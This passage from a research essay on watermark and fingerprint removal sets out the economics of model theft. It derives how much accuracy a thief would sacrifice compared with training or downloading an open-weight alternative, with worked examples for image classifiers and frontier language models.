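Let V(M) be the money that a model M is worth to the thief. The thief's alternative, M_A, is the best model the thief could train or download without using the stolen one. Removing the mark costs C_R and obtaining the alternative costs C_A. The surrogate M_S is worth having only if

V(M_S) − C_R > V(M_A) − C_A

Two of the removal studies assume something like this condition, though none states it this way. Lukas and colleagues limit the thief's labelled data because a thief with plenty of it "could train their own model" and would not need to steal one. Nasery and colleagues set aside an attack that rewords every answer with a second, equally good model, because having such a model "defeats the purpose of stealing" the first.

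If each point on some utility score U is worth *v* to the thief, the inequality gives a limit on the loss L:

L < U(M̂) − U(M_A) + (C_A − C_R)/v

The difference between the two scores is the stolen model's lead over the alternative. The last term converts any saving in cost into points. Suppose the stolen model scores 90, the alternative scores 82 and each point is worth $1,000. If removal costs $500 and the alternative costs $2,500, the thief can lose up to 8 + 2 = 10 points. The cost of the theft is not included because the thief has already paid it.

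The thief could also leave the mark in and hope that the owner never finds it. If the mark exposes the thief to an expected penalty of $3,000, and removal eliminates that risk, removal is worthwhile only if its cost and the lost utility total less than $3,000. In the example, that allows a loss of 2.5 points rather than ten. A thief who runs the model privately, where the owner cannot query it, may have no reason to remove the mark. The limit derived from the alternative is therefore an upper bound on how much utility a rational thief would give up.

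Applied literally, the inequality would give odd results for the experiments of Nasery and colleagues, because anyone can download unmarked versions of the models they tested. A real thief would lose nothing by using one, so the limit would be zero. The experiments make sense only if the small models stand in for a private model with no such substitute. The inequality also fits poorly when someone takes an open model to claim credit for it or escape its licence, since that person gains something other than a better model.

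### For a small classifier, labels matter more than computing

Lukas and colleagues put the computing cost of an ImageNet classifier at about $43 when trained from scratch and about $10 when copied by transfer learning. At the same rate, training a CIFAR-10 classifier costs about 43 cents. Saving $33 is not enough to justify a theft, so computing costs barely affect the limit.

Labelled pictures are harder to get. At an assumed price of five cents a label, labelling ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would cost $64,000, roughly 1,500 times as much as the computing. Labelling CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would cost $2,500. Specialists charge far more to label medical scans, and some datasets are not for sale.

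A stolen classifier's lead over one the thief could train therefore depends mainly on how many labelled pictures the thief already has. Removal studies rarely measure how accurate a network trained on those pictures alone would be. Aiken and colleagues come closest, reporting over 90% accuracy with half the MNIST test set. One of their marked models scored 99.90%, so its lead over a network trained on those 5,000 digits would be less than 9.9 points. If removing the watermark lowered accuracy by more than that lead, the thief would do better to train their own network.

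For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the best substitute is the curves that Lukas and colleagues plotted for copies trained on different numbers of images. The source model labeled those images. If true labels teach a network about equally well, the curves show roughly what the thief could achieve alone.

| Source model | Thief's labelled pictures | Starting point | Thief's own model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
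| CIFAR-10, 94.20% | None | – | 10%, by guessing | 84 points |
| CIFAR-10, 94.20% | 5,000 | Network trained on other pictures | About 89% | About 5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 94.20% | 16,667 (a third of the training set) | Random weights | Below 89.2% | Above 5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 94.20% | 16,667 | Network trained on other pictures | Above 89.2% | Below 5 points |
| ImageNet, 75.48% | 427,000 (a third of the training set) | Either | Below 70.5% | Above 5 points |

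The five-point rule fits some of these thieves reasonably well, although Lukas and colleagues do not justify it this way. On ImageNet, they allow a thief to have true labels for at most a third of the training pictures. A thief with that many, working alone, would fall a little short of the five-point mark. On CIFAR-10, the rule is too generous to a thief who can start from a network trained on other pictures.

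These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The copies learned from the source model's full list of probabilities, which gives more information about a picture than a single label, so a network trained on true labels might perform worse, which would make the limit larger. But the source model's answers also include mistakes that true labels would not, so that network might instead perform better, which would make the limit smaller.

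A thief with many unlabelled pictures needs fewer labels. Jagielski and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 copy on 4,000 answers from the original model, and it came within about 2.5 points of the original. A thief who labelled 4,000 pictures by hand could presumably use the same method and do about as well, which would lower the limit to the same figure.

Better starting networks can remove the reason to steal. Lukas and colleagues quote 87.5% accuracy for the network that learned ImageNet from ten examples per class. Even if that is too high for so few examples, any score above 75.48% would make the limit negative if the thief could get such a network.

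The thief can also buy the missing labels. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, at the assumed $2,500, the thief can train a model as accurate as the stolen one, so stealing only saves money. If each point of accuracy is worth $1,000, the thief can lose 2.5 points before that saving is gone. At $100 a point, the same calculation gives 25 points, but a thief who already has some labels would have a better option than buying the rest, and that option would set the limit. The more valuable the classifier, the more worthwhile it is to buy labels, and the less damage a thief should accept. This does not apply to a classifier trained on hospital records or other data that nobody else can buy, where the limit could be very wide.

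### Training a frontier model is out of reach

A frontier model is one of the most capable language models at a given time. Estimates of training costs vary by more than a factor of ten, partly because they count different things. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, counting only the training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a rough estimate of $20 million to $100 million for a leading 2025 model, mostly for hardware. Operating costs could add 50% to 100%.

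The figures for 2026 are higher. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts a training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars, relying partly on a consultancy's estimate, while *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes about $1.5 billion in a scenario model. These estimates are closer than they look. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of the final training run has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. Starting from GPT-4's $41 million, three years of growth gives about $570 million at the slower rate and $1.8 billion at the faster one.

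Even at $100 million, training a frontier model costs over two million times as much as training the ImageNet classifier. The thief would also need the machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* values a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors, the usual scale for such work in 2026, at three to five billion dollars. Hardly any thief could train a comparable model, and those with the means to do so would probably not need to steal one.

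A thief can now improve a freely available model for much less than it costs to train one, so they have less reason to accept a large loss of quality in a stolen model. If training were the only alternative, they might accept almost any loss that left the stolen model useful. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* estimates that bringing a free model up to the level of the previous frontier costs tens of millions of dollars, and projects that this will fall towards single-digit millions. Although this is a projection, it shows a problem with setting attack budgets as a share of training cost. Zhang and colleagues allow their thief 10% of the original cost, which would be $50 million for a model that cost $500 million to train. That might be enough to upgrade a free model without stealing anything.

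### The free download sets the limit

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so C_A is close to zero. The most utility a thief can give up is then the stolen model's lead over the best open-weight model, minus the cost of removal.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates this lead with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Four months at that rate is 4.7 points, so a thief whose attack lowered the stolen model's score by more than about five points would be better off downloading the best open-weight model.

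Epoch AI's direct measurement of the gap over the same months was larger, at 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The difference is probably due mainly to how Epoch AI counts the months of lag. It treats an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed model if the open model wins in at least 5% of the estimates made by resampling the benchmark scores. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months, or 7 points at 14 points a year. The direct measurement is the better basis for a limit because the thief is choosing between two models that are both available now.

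The lead also changes abruptly. In Epoch AI's later table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, while the best open-weight model of that month, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.0. On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 and cut the gap from more than ten points to about five. An attack that lowered the stolen model's score by seven points would have been worthwhile for a thief on 15 July but not on 16 July.

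Some of the movement comes from Epoch AI re-estimating the index as new scores arrive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the analysis that ended in May and by 10.7 points in the later table. A limit of exactly five or eight points would therefore be more precise than the index it is based on.

None of the removal studies discussed so far reports this index, and their losses can't easily be converted into it. A five-point fall on the index is not comparable to the five percentage points of test accuracy in the classifier rule. A study could avoid the conversion by running the best open-weight model on the same benchmarks as the surrogate. If the open model scores higher, the thief has no reason to use the surrogate on those tasks.

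The 5% loss of normalized utility used as a test case for the fingerprint attacks may already be too lenient by this standard. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated in July 2026 that closed models led open models by an average of 3.3 percentage points across leading benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. If a stolen frontier model averaged 80% on such tests, a 5% relative loss would be four points, more than that lead. Mozilla's estimate of the lead was 8 points in January 2024, half a point that August and close to zero in early 2025, so a limit fixed at any of those dates would soon have been wrong.

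Running a freely downloaded model still costs money. Mozilla's September edition lists 64 or more accelerators (processors built for AI work) for its Kimi K3 setup. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. These larger gaps matter if the stolen model is compact, because its rivals are open models of similar size. A thief with only one server could then accept a larger loss than the gap at the top suggests. The gaps do not necessarily help a thief who steals a frontier model, which probably needs a large machine too.

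### The lead shrinks while the thief uses the model

A stolen model does not improve on its own, but the free alternatives do. Suppose the stolen model starts G points ahead of the best open one, removal costs L points, and open models gain *r* points a year. After *t* years the thief's remaining lead is

G − L − rt

With G at 8 and *r* at 14, an undamaged model stays ahead for just under seven months. If removal costs four points, the lead lasts less than three and a half months. If the thief earns money in proportion to the lead at each moment, the total earned before the lead runs out is proportional to

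(G − L)²/(2r)

If the attack halves the thief's lead, the total benefit therefore falls by three quarters, because the lead is both smaller and shorter-lived. Losing a quarter of the lead reduces the benefit by about 44%. An attack can satisfy the inequality on the day of release and still earn the thief less than it cost.

Delay reduces a stolen model's lead over open models, just as damage does. If open models gain 14 points a year, a removal that takes two months to develop and test uses up 2.3 points of that lead. Open models may be gaining faster. Moonshot's flagship rose by nine points between January and July 2026, although two releases from one company are thin evidence of a trend.

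All of this lowers the limit for a frontier model. A classifier trained on private data may be much less affected, since new public models will not necessarily have learned its task.

### Small losses grow over long tasks

Many people pay for frontier models to carry out long tasks, which magnify small differences in reliability. As in the earlier example of an agent on a 100-step task, suppose the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing all *n* steps is *pⁿ*.

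| Success per step | 10 steps completed | 100 steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 94% | 54% | 0.2% |

If the stolen model succeeds on 99% of steps and the open one on 98%, an attack that lowers the stolen model's per-step success rate by one percentage point makes it no better than the open one. That attack would still be within every numerical limit in the classifier studies. A five-point drop would leave a model that almost never finishes a 100-step task.

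The length of the task does not affect which model is better. Under these assumptions, the model that is more reliable on one step is also more reliable on a hundred. Length affects how much a small difference is worth, and so how fine a limit on single-step accuracy has to be. To keep 90% of the completed tasks, as Choi and colleagues' rule would require if a study applied it to tasks instead of pictures, the thief's model must satisfy

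(p_S/p̂)ⁿ ≥ 0.9

where p̂ is the source model's reliability per step and p_S is the surrogate's. Starting from 99%, this allows a loss of about one point per step on tasks of ten steps, but only a tenth of a point on tasks of 100. A benchmark with a few hundred questions cannot detect a loss that small. The study has to run the long tasks themselves and count how many the model completes.

A small drop in single-step accuracy does less harm to agents that check their own work. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, a model that is 99% accurate on each step completes about 90% of the 100-step tasks, and a 98% model completes about 82%. The gap is less than nine points, compared with 23 without repairs. But an attack could also damage the model's ability to notice mistakes. If the 99% model repaired only half its mistakes after the attack, it would complete about 61% of the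 tasks, even though its accuracy on single steps had not changed.

On balance, long tasks call for a tighter limit on the loss in ordinary benchmark scores, but not on the loss in completed tasks, because the open model also falls further behind in completed tasks as they get longer. In the example without recovery, the thief could lose 23 percentage points of completed tasks before downloading the open model became the better choice.

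### Where open models are further behind

The average lead understates what some thieves could gain. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models. Someone who stole an unreleased model could have a lead of well over eight points and could accept a correspondingly larger loss.

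Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the gap also varies with the length of the task. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models were four to five months behind on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and about seven months behind in simulated networks, one of which involves 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. At 14 index points a year, seven months is about eight points.

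The institute considers the second result weaker because it comes from fewer scenarios. Its tests also couldn't distinguish a model that lacked the skills from one that failed to keep to a plan over a long task. Mozilla estimates a gap of only 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, so the evidence that open models fall further behind on long tasks is suggestive at best. If they do fall further behind, a thief who wants a model for such work can accept losing more of its ability.

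### Thieves who want only one skill

An average score gives every benchmark the same weight, but a thief may care about only one of them. If w_k is the value the thief places on a point of skill *k*, and s_k is the model's score on it, then

V(M) = Σ_k w_k s_k

With invented scores for three models, different thieves would reach opposite decisions.

| Skill | Stolen model | Surrogate | Best open model |
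|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 74 | 79 |
| General knowledge | 85 | 70 | 84 |
| Long agent tasks | 60 | 58 | 45 |
| Average | 75.0 | 67.3 | 69.3 |

The surrogate has lost 7.7 points on average and is worse overall than the open model. A thief who wants a general assistant or a coding tool would do better to download the open model. But a thief who wants an agent gets a score of 58 from the surrogate, compared with 45 from the open model. For that thief, any drop in the general knowledge score would not matter as long as the agent tasks did not depend on it.

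The pattern in the table loosely follows Mozilla's findings. According to Business Standard, open models nearly match closed ones in coding, instruction-following and general knowledge, but closed models are still ahead in reasoning, complex agent tasks and finding information in long texts. Thieves who want those last three skills therefore have the most to gain, and removal studies have tested those skills least.

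A thief with a narrow aim can accept a larger drop in average performance, but there is still a limit on how much of the wanted skill the model can lose. The same is true of classifiers, where someone who only needs to tell lorries from cars can ignore a surrogate's failures on frogs. However, a narrow aim may also give the thief a better alternative to stealing, because training an open model for one job is usually easier than raising it to the frontier on everything. If that training costs little, the thief will accept less loss of the wanted skill.

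### Damage that further training can repair

Further training may recover some of the accuracy a model loses in an attack. Lukas and colleagues describe several attacks that first damage the model and then retrain it to regain accuracy. One moves the weights far from their original values before retraining, and another switches off neurons that ordinary pictures never activate. The losses reported for these attacks already reflect some repair, but those reported for attacks without a repair stage may overstate the lasting damage. Zhang and colleagues, for example, brought their Mistral model back above 90% of its original accuracy on four tests by adding retraining examples.

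Studies should therefore apply the limit to the repaired model and include the repair in C_R. If they apply the limit before the repair, they have to raise the allowed loss by the amount the thief could recover with little effort. They also need to check for the mark again after the repair, particularly if the thief used the stolen model's answers as training data, since those answers could restore part of the mark.

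With small classifiers, repair is limited mostly by how many labelled pictures the thief has, and more pictures would also improve the thief's alternative. Similarly, a thief with the data and computing power to improve a damaged surrogate of a frontier model could use them on the open model instead. If the same training adds three points to both, the gap between them stays the same. Repair gives the surrogate an advantage only if it recovers old abilities faster than the open model learns new ones. This is plausible, because much of what the surrogate learned should still be in its weights, but confirming it would require an experiment that gives both models the same training.

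### Choosing a limit when the thief is unknown

Researchers rarely know which kind of thief they face, so the inequality gives a range of limits. For CIFAR-10, thieves with some labelled data had limits from about 2.5 points to somewhat above five, and a thief with very few labels could accept a much larger loss. For a frontier model in mid-2026, the range was roughly five to ten points on Epoch AI's index, and only a few percentage points on conventional benchmarks.

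The right limit depends on the claim. An owner who calls a mark robust should use the loosest plausible limit, because the mark has to withstand even the thief with the worst alternatives. A researcher who reports a successful removal should use the strictest, to show that even a thief with good alternatives would want the result. Aiken and colleagues' removal of Adi and colleagues' mark, which lost 7.1 points on CIFAR-10, supports neither claim. A thief who could train a model almost as good as the original would not want the damaged model, but one who has only a few hundred labelled pictures would still accept it.
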